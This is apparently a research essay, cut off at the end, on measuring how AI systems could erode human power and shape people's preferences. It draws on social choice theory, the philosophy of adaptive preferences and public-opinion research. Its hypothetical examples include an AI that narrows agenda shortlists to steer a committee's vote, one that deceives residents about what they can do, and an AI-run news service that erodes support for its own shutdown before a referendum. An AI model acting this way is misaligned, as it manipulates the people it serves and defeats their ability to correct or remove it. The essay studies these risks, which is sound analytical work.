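Moon and Boudreaux count the groups that can settle a choice instead of the outcomes people can reach. Their model comes from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Two of its three metrics describe minimal coalitions, which are groups that can settle a choice but would lose that ability if any member left.

In a committee of five people who decide by majority vote, any three members can settle a choice, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all of them human. If an AI system replaces one member, four of the ten are still fully human. After a second replacement, only one is fully human. After a third, none is, and the three AI systems can decide everything without the two remaining people. Over the three replacements, the human share of seats falls evenly from 100 to 40 percent, but the first replacement removes six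 of the ten fully human coalitions.

The end state in Moon and Boudreaux's model is a single minimal coalition that decides every question. That coalition could be one human dictator, so researchers also need to know who belongs to it. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives reasons why people might not recover from an end state controlled by AI systems. The systems would have to agree to return power, and by then people might lack the skills to use it. Removing AI from many institutions at once would also be costly.

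Boudreaux considers agenda control the subtlest way AI can reduce human agency, because people never find out about the options it excludes. Suppose the five committee members are all human, but an AI system reduces 40 proposals to a shortlist of three. If it favors a plan that every member would rank tenth, it can list that plan with two that they like even less. All five then vote for the AI system's plan. Every minimal coalition still consists only of humans, so counting members would show no loss. But the number of outcomes the committee can reach has fallen from 40 to 3, or from 5.3 bits to 1.6.

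RAND suggests watching for warning signs by tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision an AI system handles. A low override rate could mean that the recommendations are good or that people have stopped checking them. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes distinguishing the two by sending the human overseers some cases they ought to reject and seeing whether they do.

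### Which goals to count

Attainability scores depend on how finely a researcher divides outcomes. Suppose a city takes away residents' say over whether to build a prison but lets them choose its paint from 1,024 colors. They lose a 1-bit choice and gain a 10-bit one. Few people would call that a gain in influence, but a researcher has to judge that some outcomes matter more than others to explain why.

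Weighting outcomes by how much people care about them brings back the problem with Bob, so some theorists instead use the preferences that a person could reasonably hold. Costella points out that no definition of "reasonable" has wide support. One could instead derive reasonable preferences from a person's deeper values, but people may not know how every option ranks under each of their values, and outsiders are even less likely to know.

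Costella proposes asking whether an option helps people express their values through their choices. People can express something by turning an option down, so an option can matter even to someone who would never take it. On this view, Bob expresses more about himself by choosing to farm if he could have become a doctor. The idea also explains why a thousand similar paint colors add little.

Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving the list of possible goals from what language models have learned about human goals in general, which would remove the need for data about individuals. But language models learn from what people write, so the list could leave out goals that people have stopped writing about. If AI had persuaded the public to drop a demand, the demand might also disappear from the list, and preferences would have affected the count after all. Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient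 but inaccurate choice of goals could lead to "wishful thinking". Researchers can reduce the risk by publishing their lists and showing how the score changes from one list to another.

### Can a measure ignore preferences entirely?

Dowding, who defended the separation of power from luck, has also questioned whether researchers can leave preferences out of freedom. In *Counterfactual success again*, Dowding and van Hees say they want a conception of freedom that could eventually be used to compare groups and whole societies. A year earlier, they had argued that preference-free definitions avoid Berlin's problem but produce other counterintuitive results. They concluded that describing constraints partly by the intentions of the people who impose them might help.

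Carter and Kramer (2008), in *How Changes in One's Preferences can Affect One's Freedom*, reply by distinguishing two ways freedom can depend on preferences. It would depend on them directly if the prisoner became free just by liking the cell, which Carter and Kramer agree is unacceptable. It depends on them indirectly when a change in preferences changes something else, which then affects what the person can do. They argue this indirect dependence is unavoidable and unobjectionable.

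Recommender systems provide many examples of indirect dependence. Suppose a user loses interest in local politics and stops clicking on stories about it, so the feed stops showing them. A year later, the user wouldn't know about a public meeting in time to attend. The loss of interest reduced what the user could do only by changing the feed. An attainability measure can include the lost option without treating any preference as better than another. But researchers can't measure the available options once and assume they will stay the same as preferences drift.

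### Beliefs about what is possible

Heitzig and Potham's score depends on what people know, so persuasion can change it. Suppose an AI system falsely convinces residents that the law forbids building on four of the eight school sites. They would never ask for those sites, so their score falls from 3 bits to 2. If the system instead convinces them that the four sites are ugly, the score stays at 3, because residents who wanted one of those sites could still get it. The score therefore reflects changes in people's factual beliefs about what they can do, but not changes in what they value.

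LibreTexts describes research by Tania Burchardt on people born in Britain in 1970. Among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced who chose to do so. Some may have believed that further education wasn't open to them, while others may have stopped wanting it. The two explanations are hard to separate in practice, but an attainability measure would count a loss of power only for those who believed it wasn't open.

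False beliefs can also increase attainment. Suppose everyone on a street would help clear the snow if they expected their neighbors to help, but nobody expects this. An AI system could falsely tell each of them that the others have already agreed. The street would get cleared, and by this metric the residents would have more power because the system deceived them. Heitzig and Potham list this kind of manipulation as a possible side effect of maximizing their metric. They suggest penalizing the gap between how people expect one another to behave and how they actually behave. But they are not sure the effect is undesirable, since it would occur only when it increased people's combined power.

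### Power that people have only together

Calculating power one person at a time can miss a collective loss. Suppose the committee of five is now choosing between two plans, and one member knows nothing about how the other four will vote. Whichever plan that member wants passes 69 percent of the time. With ζ = 2, the member's score is about −0.08 bits, but the committee as a whole can have either plan, so its score is 1 bit.

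If an AI system took over and tossed a coin instead, each member's score would drop noticeably, to −1. But in an electorate of about a million, one vote almost never decides the result, so each voter's score is already −0.998. If the AI system replaced that election with a coin toss, the voters would lose all control over the result, but their individual scores would hardly change.

Heitzig and Potham mention the alternative of calculating the power of groups to reach shared goals, which avoids this. That seems necessary for questions about a whole society, but it requires judging which groups could realistically act together, because a million people who would win if they agreed may have no way to organize.

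### Attainable outcomes that nobody will come to want

The score also treats the AI system's current behavior as fixed. If an AI-run agency happens to grant every request, residents can reach every goal, even if the agency could start refusing tomorrow. Pettit made a similar point against Berlin's later view, arguing that prisoners who charm the guards into unlocking the door can leave only as long as the guards still like them. Oberman's guaranteed value addresses this by assuming the worst advice, and a researcher could report it alongside the score.

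A harder problem arises when people could obtain an outcome if they kept wanting it, but an AI system changes their minds before they can. Suppose a country's voters can shut down its AI-run news service by referendum, and the service would comply. A measure of attainability that assumes a majority for closure would count the shutdown as attainable. But a referendum takes two years to organize, and the service reduces support for closure by a fifth every six months, so support that starts at 60 percent falls below 25 percent by the vote. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assume that a person's goal stays fixed over the period they study. That assumption is reasonable when someone is booking a train, but not during a two-year campaign in which the service can change voters' goals.

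Researchers could use a stricter rule that counts an outcome only if people who began to want it would still want it by the time they could get it. This rule would exclude the shutdown, but it would also exclude a badly designed tax that voters supported at first and rejected after two years of public debate, even though they were fully able to pass it. To apply the rule sensibly, researchers would have to decide whether people had changed their own minds.

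## Which preference changes count as people's own

None of the four measures can show by itself whether a changed preference is still a person's own. Philosophers have mostly discussed this question in work on adaptive preferences. They disagree about what is wrong with such preferences, and some doubt that being adaptive is ever the problem.

### Sour grapes and character planning

Elster (1983), in *Sour grapes*, asked why a society should aim to satisfy people's wants if people adjust those wants to what they can get. The fox in the fable thinks the grapes are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor justification for keeping them from him. Yet a utilitarian who judges policies by how well they satisfy wants would see no loss in doing so. If people always came to like whatever they got, their satisfaction would give a government no reason to prefer one policy to another.

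Elster did not object to every adjustment of this kind. He contrasted the fox with people who practice character planning, which means deliberately training oneself to want what one can have, as the ancient Stoics recommended. A runner with a permanent knee injury might decide to stop thinking about marathons and learn to love swimming. Elster thought such people can remain autonomous because they choose the change, whereas the fox does not notice his mind changing.

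Choosing a preference change is probably not enough to make it a person's own. In *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, Colburn (2011) notes David Zimmerman's worry that people whose options have shrunk drastically may consciously try to get rid of the desires that now make them unhappy. On Elster's view, this self-abnegation is hard to tell apart from character planning. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010), adds that most adjustments are neither fully deliberate nor fully unconscious. For example, someone who burns old photographs after a breakup is trying to change what they want but has no long-term plan for doing so.

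Colburn agrees with Elster that adaptive preferences undermine autonomy, but attributes the problem to covert influence. Colburn defines this as an explanation of a preference that the person is necessarily unaware of. If the fox realized that he called the grapes sour only because they were out of reach, he could hardly go on believing they were sour. By contrast, a person who has forgotten why they love the sea could learn the reason and love it just as much. Colburn even allows hidden methods if the person openly decides to use them, as when a gambler asks an expert to weaken the urge to bet with techniques the gambler won't notice.

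Enoch (2020) points out in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* that causes we are unaware of shape many of our preferences, and perhaps all of them. An unconscious origin therefore doesn't make adaptive preferences special, which counts against both accounts. Colburn's word "necessarily" narrows the problem to causes that must stay hidden, but a researcher would find it hard to tell whether an influence must stay hidden or has just gone unnoticed.

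Enoch also shows that many supposed examples involve no change of preference. Suppose a teenager would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer, and discovers that she lacks the talent to compose. If she now chooses philosophy over law, she ranks her options as before. Her preference is adaptive only if she would now choose philosophy even if she could become a great composer. The same check applies to the residents who lost their bus line. Those who have bought cars have less use for a bus, which is an ordinary reason to value it less. Their preference is adaptive in Enoch's sense only if they value the bus less just because they can't have it. Researchers can't tell these reasons apart by asking residents in a survey whether they would pay for a bus.

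### Contentment under deprivation

Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, is more concerned with what a preference is for than with how it arose. According to Breakey, she accepts that people are better off for having given up the childhood wish to fly. She worries that people can also give up things that are central to a good life. For example, women in a village where no woman has ever gone to school may not ask for schooling, and a government that followed their preferences would never provide it. Nussbaum therefore argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for policy, and she proposes a list of central capabilities that governments should secure for everyone, including people who don't want them.

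People can still turn down what is on Nussbaum's list, so a woman who has access to a school doesn't have to attend it. This makes the proposal less paternalistic, but someone still has to write the list. Nussbaum acknowledges that the proposal goes against preferences many women seem to have about their own lives, and that her idea of choice, which emphasizes critical reasoning, doesn't describe the way many people reason.

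Some people stop asking for things they still want because they are resigned to going without. Breakey describes people who have learned that nothing they do helps, or have come to believe that their wishes don't count. Breakey suggests that people may be unable to adapt to widespread powerlessness as they do to other hardships, and that some control over one's life may therefore be a basic need. This possibility gives researchers a reason to ask people whether they think their wishes matter, as well as what they want.

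The philosopher Serene Khader shares Nussbaum's concern with harm but is more worried about outsiders who treat deprived people as dupes. According to a review of her 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with basic flourishing, that people form in conditions that don't support flourishing, and that we believe they might change if they examined it and had better conditions. The definition doesn't require people to be irrational or unaware of what they are doing. Khader avoids saying that bad conditions cause the preference, because this would portray people as mere victims of their circumstances.

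Khader describes three mistakes that outsiders make. They assume that people like what they choose, when people may only be making the best of bad options. They overlook trade-offs that others impose on people. For example, a woman who has unprotected sex with her husband despite the risk of HIV may be protecting her income and her physical safety, not undervaluing her health. Outsiders also mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one. Khader proposes that outsiders and the people concerned work out together what flourishing requires, starting from a deliberately vague idea of it.

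The review accepts much of this but objects to Khader's claim that adaptive preferences don't indicate a lack of autonomy. Khader argues partly that calling people nonautonomous leads to disrespectful or ineffective policies. That may be a good reason to avoid the description, but it doesn't show that the description is false. Khader also admits that some people may still not prefer to flourish after deliberation.

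In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, Dorsey (2018) doubts that adaptive preferences deserve their own category. Dorsey takes no position on whether the usual examples are problematic but argues that, if they are, it can't be because they are adaptive. For example, two people might both want to eat dangerously little, one after losing interest in food when it was scarce and the other after copying a diet from a magazine. If we are worried about the damage to their health, we should worry equally about both, even though only one of them adapted.

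*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) replies that some people who adapt make a distinctive mistake. In its example, a car buyer cares more about fuel efficiency than about an elegant interior because of a long commute. When the efficient car becomes unavailable, the buyer decides that the interior matters more. The commute is just as long, so nothing that justified the original ranking has changed. This account of the mistake seems right, but it doesn't show that the new preference isn't the buyer's own, because people can reason badly and still make up their own minds.

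### Enoch's case for discounting some preferences

Enoch defends discounting some adaptive preferences because injustice shaped them. His main example is a woman in a highly conservative community who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She fully endorses this preference. If endorsement were enough for autonomy, her preference would be autonomous, but Enoch thinks her wholehearted endorsement may instead show how deep the oppression goes.

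The content of the preference can't be the whole problem either. A woman in a society without such expectations might make the same sacrifice out of love, and it would then be her own choice. Enoch concludes that the two women differ in how their preferences formed. An unjust social order shaped the first woman's preference by violating her rights, so she is not the author of her own life when she acts on it.

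Injustice makes a preference less a person's own only if it shapes the preference in a particular way, and Enoch has no general rule for what that way is. In his example, a kidnapper locks someone in a room with a piano for years. If the victim still loves playing after being released, that love is the victim's own, because the injustice was incidental to it. In other cases, how autonomous a preference is depends on how serious the injustice was and how large a part it played.

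People can also make a preference their own later, perhaps by understanding where it came from and then embracing it. Breakey's example is Amy, whose parents hoped to make a fortune from her talent for tennis and forced her to practice relentlessly as a child. As an adult she loves the game, and stopping her from playing would harm her. She could condemn what her parents did and still want to play.

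Enoch's account depends on a theory of justice. On a demanding theory, injustice has shaped so many preferences that few are fully autonomous. Enoch accepts this and considers it a worry about politics rather than his account. That is a reasonable reply in philosophy, but if we measured human influence this way, two researchers could agree on exactly how an AI system changed public opinion and still report different levels of influence because they disagree about whether the system wronged anyone.

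### Four tests

These accounts suggest four tests for whether a changed preference counts as a person's own:

- Cause: Did the preference arise in an acceptable way? Elster would look for unconscious adjustment to the available options, Colburn for covert influence and Enoch for injustice.
- Endorsement: Would the person accept the history of the preference on learning it? Enoch attributes a test of this kind to the philosopher John Christman. Bruckner asks only whether the person would endorse the preference itself on reflection, which is easier to satisfy. Amy would endorse her love of tennis but probably not the way she acquired it.
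- Reversal: Does the old preference return when the lost option does? Breakey argues that the dislikes Elster describes often cover a desire that never went away, so people drop them quickly once they can have the thing. Khader's definition also refers to what people would want in better conditions.
- Harm: Does the preference damage the person's basic interests? Both Nussbaum and Khader rely on a version of this test.

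A quick reversal is fairly good evidence that a change was superficial, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that the new preference is the person's own. The woman who goes hungry, for example, may well refuse a larger share the first time someone offers it.

### Three cases

No source applies these tests to AI, so the following cases are invented.

A town starts charging people to drive into the center. Most residents oppose the charge, but two years later the streets are quieter and most support it. Someone who opposes a nuclear power plant asks a chatbot about it, reads accurate arguments in its favor and comes to support it. Another person used to watch documentaries, concerts and football, but after a year on a feed tuned for engagement wants to watch little except clips of people arguing.

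| Test | Town | Chatbot user | Feed user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Passes if residents like the results, doubtful if they have just given up on repeal | Passes, because the arguments are about the plant | Doubtful, and depends on whose account one uses |
| Endorsement | Probably passes | Passes unless the user learns that the arguments were one-sided | Probably fails |
| Reversal | Passes if support survives a real chance of repeal | Hardly applies, because the user lost no option | May pass, because the new tastes may last |
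| Harm | Passes for most residents, but not for those who can no longer get to work | Passes | Usually passes |

In the town, as with the lost bus line, residents may have learned from experience or just got used to something they couldn't change. Asking them whether they like the charge won't show which happened. The council could offer a binding vote on repeal and see whether support drops. Even then, some residents will have sold their cars and have a good reason to keep the charge. The harm test gives different answers for different people. If night-shift workers without a bus have come to support a charge they can't afford, the test counts against their support but not anyone else's.

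The chatbot user seems to be the clearest example of someone who changed their own mind. Enoch describes a rational change of preference as a response to facts about the thing one wants. Wanting something because the wanting is useful is more like believing the number of stars is even because someone pays you to. The accurate arguments gave the user facts about the plant. But suppose the developer had told the chatbot to leave out the plant's likely cost overruns. Every argument would still be accurate, but the user might reject how their preference was formed if they learned of the omission. The simplest check is to show the user the missing arguments and ask again.

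A harm test can also be too broad. In this case, sound arguments might persuade the user to support a plant that lowers the value of their house. If any loss to a person counted as harm, the test would discount the new opinion even though the user reached it by listening to good reasons. Khader's version avoids this because it covers only threats to basic flourishing.

The results of the tests differ most for the feed. The user could still search for documentaries at any time, so this isn't a case of sour grapes. Colburn's account applies if the tastes changed only because the user couldn't see what was happening, but many people keep watching even though they know that feeds are designed to hold their attention. For Enoch, the answer depends on whether the company wronged the user, for example by lying about how the feed works. Most users would probably object if they learned that a company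 had narrowed their tastes to sell more advertising, so the change would fail the endorsement test. It would usually pass the harm test, because a taste for clips of arguments doesn't threaten anyone's basic interests unless it makes them lose sleep, work or friends.

The reversal test could reward a company for changing its users more permanently. A change in taste counts against the company if the old tastes return when the user leaves the feed, but it passes if the feed changed the user so thoroughly that the old tastes never return. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching off the algorithm on X didn't undo the changes it had made to users' opinions.

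A baseline measure attributes the changes in both the chatbot user and the feed user to AI, and the change in the town to other causes. Under the cause and endorsement tests, the chatbot user instead belongs with the town and only the feed user is a doubtful case, which seems closer to what most people would say. For individuals, the endorsement test is probably the most practical of the four. A researcher can explain to users how their preferences changed and ask what they think of the change, without first needing a theory of justice or of the good life.

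### Whole populations

The endorsement test is less reliable for a whole population because, as Sahoo describes, AI systems that shape a culture also shape the standards people use to judge them. Suppose 60 percent of users object when researchers first explain how a feed changes tastes. Over the next five years, the feed recommends many articles defending personalized feeds, and only 20 percent then object. The feed would appear much more acceptable on the endorsement test, even though it still changes tastes in the same way.

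Enoch suggests that when people embrace a preference that began in injustice, their motives for embracing it must also be free of that injustice's influence. One can check this for Amy, whose parents no longer control her and who can talk to people they never influenced. In a population where everyone has used the same assistants since childhood, researchers may find no standards that the assistants didn't affect. They could ask people for their standards before a system spreads and compare later answers with these. But people can also improve their standards over time, so a difference would not prove manipulation.

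Influence also spreads from person to person. Suppose a company manipulates a tenth of a town's residents into supporting a new stadium, and those residents then persuade their neighbors in ordinary conversation. For Enoch, an injustice usually counts against a preference only if it wrongs the person who holds that preference. The company wronged the first group, but it is less clear that it wronged the neighbors, who heard sincere arguments from friends. A test applied to one person at a time might therefore discount only a small part of the support, even if none of it would exist without the manipulation.

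Whoever decides which preferences to discount also gains power. Suppose 1,000 people vote on a law, with 550 in favor and 450 against. A commission finds that AI manipulated a fifth of the supporters and removes their votes, so the law loses by 440 to 450. If the commission had found that AI manipulated only a sixth of them, about 92 people, the law would have passed. The outcome would depend on both the commission's estimate and its choice of test, since the endorsement test and the harm test would rarely identify the same people. The commission's members might also see manipulation more readily in opinions they dislike.

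Enoch argues that the mere fact that a preference isn't fully autonomous is never a reason to interfere with it. He thinks governments should instead try to prevent the unjust conditions that produce such preferences. He distinguishes living by one's own deep commitments from sovereignty, which means having the last word on a matter. The woman who goes hungry may not be living by her own deep commitments, but overruling her would still violate her sovereignty. He adds that outsiders often can't tell whether injustice shaped a preference or whether someone is choosing the best of several bad options.

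Researchers can follow this advice by separating what a preference entitles people to from what it is evidence of. Enoch notes that someone who picks the best of several bad options has consented to that option over the others, but not to having so few. Similarly, citizens whose opinions an AI system shaped should keep their votes, and the government should carry out what they decide, but a researcher doesn't have to take the result as evidence that the public controls that system. Elster's argument about the fox is likewise compatible with letting the fox refuse the grapes.

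This gives researchers much less power than the commission has, because no one loses a vote. They could also reduce their discretion by publishing how their estimate changes from one test to another. The protection would disappear if a court could use their estimate to annul a referendum, because the choice of test could then decide the result again.

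## Whether public opinion leads policy or follows it

Political scientists have studied for decades how politicians, parties and the press shape people's opinions, as AI systems can. Democratic governments often do what their citizens want, but they could be following public opinion or leading it.

*A forum on representation and responsiveness in public policy* (Ryan, 2026) introduces a recent debate on the question in the *Journal of Public Policy*. In the main essay, Christopher Wlezien argues that governments respond to the public, though unevenly and mostly on issues many people care about. The political theorist Samuel Bagg replies that Wlezien's evidence can't establish whether those responses reflect public power, because it doesn't show who shaped the public's opinions.

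### Wlezien's equation

Wlezien writes the relationship between opinion and policy as

policy = a + B × preferred policy + error

This is Matsusaka's regression with policy itself in place of what a legislator does. The slope B, which Matsusaka calls β, is the amount by which policy rises when the level the typical citizen wants rises by one unit. The constant a represents any steady tendency to provide more or less than people want.

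Suppose the citizens of one state want to spend $200 more per pupil than the citizens of another. If B is 0.5, the first state will on average spend $100 more per pupil. If B is 1 and a is 0, policy matches preferences on average, though individual states can still spend more or less than their citizens want. If B is above 1, policy differs more between states than preferences do.

B could be positive because policy follows opinion or because citizens come to favor whatever their governments do. Wlezien argues against the second explanation with two findings. Changes in opinion tend to come before changes in policy, and opinion is often "thermostatic", meaning that when people get more of a policy, their support for increasing it further falls.

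### The thermostat

Surveys rarely ask people how much their government should spend. They ask whether it spends too little, too much or about the right amount. In the thermostat model, the answer depends on the gap between the level people prefer, P*, and the level they have, P:

R = P* − P

R is the increase they want. A heating thermostat works in a similar way, calling for heat until the room reaches the set temperature.

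Suppose a town spends $50 million a year on buses and its residents would prefer $60 million. The council raises spending to $58 million and then to $65 million. The table shows the increase residents want, in millions of dollars, under three assumptions about how the council's increases affect the level residents prefer.

| Actual spending | Preferred level stays at 60 | Preferred level moves half as far as spending | Preferred level moves as far as spending |
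|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 58 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 65 | −5 | 2.5 | 10 |

If residents adapted fully, they would want the same increase however much the council spent. A fall in demand is therefore evidence against full adaptation but compatible with partial adaptation. In the middle column, residents come to prefer $67.5 million only because the council kept spending more, yet they still behave like a thermostat. Researchers can't use the size of the fall to tell the first two columns apart, because surveys measure the share of people who want more spending, not how much more they want.

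The test would detect the AI system in the worked example. As the policy shrank from 50 to 5.4, a thermostatic public would have asked for larger increases. Instead, the increase people wanted fell from 50 to 5.4, because their preferences fell faster than the policy did.

In *The Public as Thermostat*, Wlezien (1995) tested the model on US federal spending from 1977 to 1991. He subtracted the percentage of survey respondents who said the government spent too much from the percentage who said it spent too little, then compared yearly changes in this net support with the money Congress appropriated. When defense appropriations rose by 1 percent after inflation, net support for more defense spending fell by 2.7 percentage points. Net support rose when Americans came to dislike the Soviet Union more, presumably because they saw a greater threat.

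The public responded much less to social spending. A 1 percent rise in total appropriations for five social programs lowered net support by 0.18 points. Except on welfare, people didn't measurably respond to appropriations for individual programs, perhaps because the news rarely covers them.

The defense result is based on only 15 yearly observations, but *Representing Defense*, which compares the United States and Western Europe, reports a thermostatic response in all five democracies it covers.

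Wlezien also points out that if higher spending made some people more supportive of spending, a negative response would be harder to find. He still found one, so any such adaptation was too weak to hide the thermostatic response.

*What moves (spending) mood?* (Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin, 2025) extended the test to 2019 for education, the environment, health and welfare. On average, an extra $100 billion of total social spending lowered net support by about 2.4 points, but education showed no reliable response. Net support was also about 3 points lower under Democratic presidents at the same level of spending, which suggests that some people judge what the government is doing partly by who is in office.

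Neither study observes the preferred level directly. Van Hauwaert and colleagues estimate it partly from the size of the economy, because people want more social spending when the economy grows. But actual social spending also grew with the economy (correlation 0.95). Preferred and actual spending therefore rose together for four decades, and the thermostat model can't explain why people came to want more.

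### Which changes first

In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, Page and Shapiro (1983) compared changes in American opinion with changes in policy from 1935 to 1979. The two often moved in the same direction, especially when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was prominent. They concluded that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion, and called opinion "often a proximate cause of policy". They also warned against concluding that American politics is responsive to opinion throughout. A proximate cause is only the most immediate one, so their conclusion allows that someone else moved opinion first.

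Later time-series studies mostly agree that opinion moves before policy. *The impact of public opinion on voting and policymaking* (Ahrens, 2024) cites several that find shifts in opinion predict later changes in policy, but not the reverse.

This kind of evidence depends on precise dates. An earlier study of US defense spending found no thermostatic response, and Wlezien attributes this partly to its use of yearly poll averages. Most of the public's response to a defense budget appears within weeks of the decision, so a yearly average mixes opinions from before and after it.

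Even if we know exactly when public opinion and policy changed, the order alone doesn't tell us whether the public led, because a persuader can act before both changes. Suppose a government wants to introduce a tax in 2028 and starts promoting it in 2026. Support rises in 2027 and the tax follows a year later, just as it would if the government had waited for the public to ask for it. The elite in Kunievsky's model always shifts public opinion before enacting the policy it wants.

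Some researchers use instrumental variables instead. An instrument is something that changes opinion and can affect policy only through opinion. If policy differs between places where the instrument differs, opinion must be the reason. Ahrens reviews studies that use voter demographics and political institutions as instruments and find that opinion affects policy.

The weak point is the assumption that the instrument affects policy only through public opinion. Suppose researchers use the age of the population as an instrument for support for pensions. An older country may well have more people who favor generous pensions, but it also spends more on pensions because more people qualify for them. Researchers would then attribute to public opinion spending that would have happened anyway. Institutions have the same weakness as instruments, since voting rules can affect both what people want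 and what governments are able to pass. These studies add some support to Wlezien's side, but less than an experiment would.

### Supporters who follow their party

Other research finds opinion following politicians. *Endogenous Preferences and the Study of Institutions* (Gerber and Jackson, 1993) examines American opinion on civil rights between 1956 and 1964 and on the Vietnam War between 1968 and 1972. The main parties changed their positions on these issues during those years, and the relationship between people's party and their opinions changed at the same time. Gerber and Jackson conclude that elections help form the preferences they are supposed to register.

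The match in timing could also arise if people kept their opinions and changed parties. Surveys that interview the same people repeatedly are better at distinguishing this from a change of opinion. In a Danish case that Ahrens describes, the Liberals and the Danish People's Party unexpectedly reversed their position on unemployment insurance overnight, between two rounds of a survey. Their supporters became more hostile to the insurance, while supporters of other parties did not.

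Experiments also suggest that politicians can shape public opinion. In one that Ahrens reviews, American legislators sent their constituents official letters that took randomly chosen positions. Constituents tended to adopt those positions, even when the letters gave no good reason for them. But people who know an issue well, or whose values or material interests conflict with their party's new position, are more likely to keep their original view. Ahrens describes public opinion as an "elastic corridor" that limits what parties can do but that parties can also stretch.

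These results and the finding that opinion usually moves before policy can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Suppose one party endorses a new tax and the other attacks it. Support rises ten points among the first party's voters and falls ten points among the second's. If the parties are equally large, average support doesn't change.

At least a tenth of voters must have changed their minds, and more if some moved against their own party. A study of the whole public would miss these changes because their effects cancel out, which happens only while the parties disagree.

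### Stockholm's congestion charge

Sometimes support clearly follows policy. In January 2006, Stockholm began a seven-month trial of a charge on cars entering and leaving the city center. In polls shortly beforehand, little more than a third of residents supported it. During the trial, traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. In a referendum that September, 53 percent of valid votes in the city favored bringing the charge back. It became permanent in August 2007, and by 2011 about 70 percent of residents supported it.

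The visible fall in traffic is a more likely reason for much of the early rise in support than simple adaptation, which doesn't explain the referendum well. The trial had ended in July, so there was no charge when people voted, and anyone who simply preferred the status quo would have voted to keep it that way. The later rise is harder to interpret because the charge was permanent by then, and residents may have been learning about it, getting used to it, or both.

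The change in opinion in Stockholm is compatible with the thermostatic model, since a resident could come to approve of the congestion charge and still oppose raising it. But a researcher who asked only whether the charge should go up or down could miss most of it.

### Bagg's reply

Bagg accepts much of Wlezien's reading of the individual studies, but argues that the timing and thermostat tests rule out only crude forms of reverse causation, in which the public approves of whatever its government has just done. The tests don't rule out a third party that moves both opinion and policy.

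Suppose a construction company wants a state to spend more on highways. It pays for a year of news stories about traffic jams and also lobbies the legislature. The figures are invented and in millions of dollars.

| Year | Preferred spending | Actual spending | Increase people want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| After the news stories | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| After the legislature acts | 70 | 70 | 0 |

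The state passes both tests because opinion moved before policy and residents stopped wanting more spending once spending rose. The figures would be the same if residents had noticed the traffic jams themselves and the legislature had followed public opinion.

The legislature may have acted because voters wanted more highways. In that case opinion did affect policy, although the company had shaped that opinion. Or the legislature may have acted because of the lobbying and would have spent the money whatever voters thought. Then opinion had no effect, and a positive B is misleading.

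Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, finds some evidence that public opinion matters apart from lobbying. In Gilens's data on 1,779 proposed US policies, policy change reflects the general public's preferences even after accounting for the positions of business and mass-membership interest groups. Accounting for those positions can't show who shaped the public's preferences.

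Researchers studying the US Supreme Court face the same difficulty. *The supreme court as a countermajoritarian institution?* finds a positive relationship in both directions between public opinion and the Court's decisions from 1956 to 1989. The justices never face an election, so they have less reason than politicians to follow public opinion. *How Public Opinion Constrains the U.S. Supreme Court* (2011) discusses the alternative explanation that the same social forces change the views of both the justices and the public.

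A third party, such as the news media, may also shape public opinion. In *What Moves Public Opinion?*, Page, Shapiro and Dempsey found that the content of television news accounted for a large share of the changes in Americans' policy preferences from one survey to the next. Commentators and experts strongly moved opinion in the direction they argued for. Interest groups tended to move opinion away from their own positions, which suggests that a group does better if someone more trusted makes its case. But commentators may partly have reflected a wider consensus, so the result doesn't show that they created the opinions.

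Wlezien acknowledges that the public and politicians may respond separately to the same things, and that researchers can't easily test for this. He also thinks some persuasion is unobjectionable, and compares politics to a market. Nobody was planning to buy an iPhone before Apple made one, but customers could decline to buy it, and rivals could offer something else. Like Hayek's defense of advertising, this comparison depends on real competition.

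Bagg doubts that political competition gives enough protection. He argues that people form many of their political opinions by following prominent members of groups they identify with, and that the wealthy can influence which identities seem important and what those identities imply. In his view, even if a government responds to public opinion, that doesn't show the public has much power. He doesn't conclude that anyone else should decide what people really want.

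The objection is right about what the tests can detect, but it doesn't establish how often one group moves both opinion and policy, and Bagg offers no estimate. Scudder and Grillos, who also reply to Wlezien, add that some influence of politics on preferences is healthy, since public debate is partly meant to let people change their minds. They suggest studying whether officials give citizens a fair hearing, as well as whether policy matches opinion. In the highway example, investigators could use this approach to find out whom the legislators listened to.

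### An AI system that moves both

None of these studies involved AI, so we can only infer how they apply to it. An AI system could be an unusually effective third party if citizens ask it about politics and officials use the same system to draft policy. Suppose its answers and drafts both slightly favor highways. Citizens change their minds over a few months, and the legislature acts the following year because laws take longer to pass. Opinion would lead policy and the thermostat would work normally, even if the system had caused both changes.

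Party cues partly cancel out because parties disagree. If supporters of every party consulted the same assistant, it could push them all in one direction. That would shift average opinion, and a researcher might mistake the shift for a spontaneous change in what the public wants.

An AI system could also weaken the thermostat without changing what anyone prefers. People can respond to a policy only if they know roughly what the government is doing, which may be why Americans responded so much more to defense spending than to particular social programs. Suppose the bus town's residents still want $60 million of spending and get $50 million, but their assistant tells them the town spends $58 million. They would ask for $2 million more instead of $10 million. Researchers could detect this by asking people how much they think is being spent and checking their answers against the budget.

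Separating the other effects would require comparing places where citizens and officials differ in their use of the system. If spending rose where only officials used the system, public opinion could not be the whole explanation. If spending rose where only citizens used it, and only after they had changed their minds, the system probably affected spending by changing public opinion. These comparisons would need the same precautions as other estimates of what people would want without AI, because citizens and officials also learn from places where more people use the system.

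## How far AI systems change what people want

In experiments, chatbots have changed many people's views on a political issue in about ten minutes, but most of the change fades within months. Chatbots seem to have much less effect in ordinary use, where people rarely discuss politics with them. The algorithms that choose posts on social media changed some opinions slightly in one large experiment and had no detectable effect in another.

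### Conversations with a persuasive chatbot

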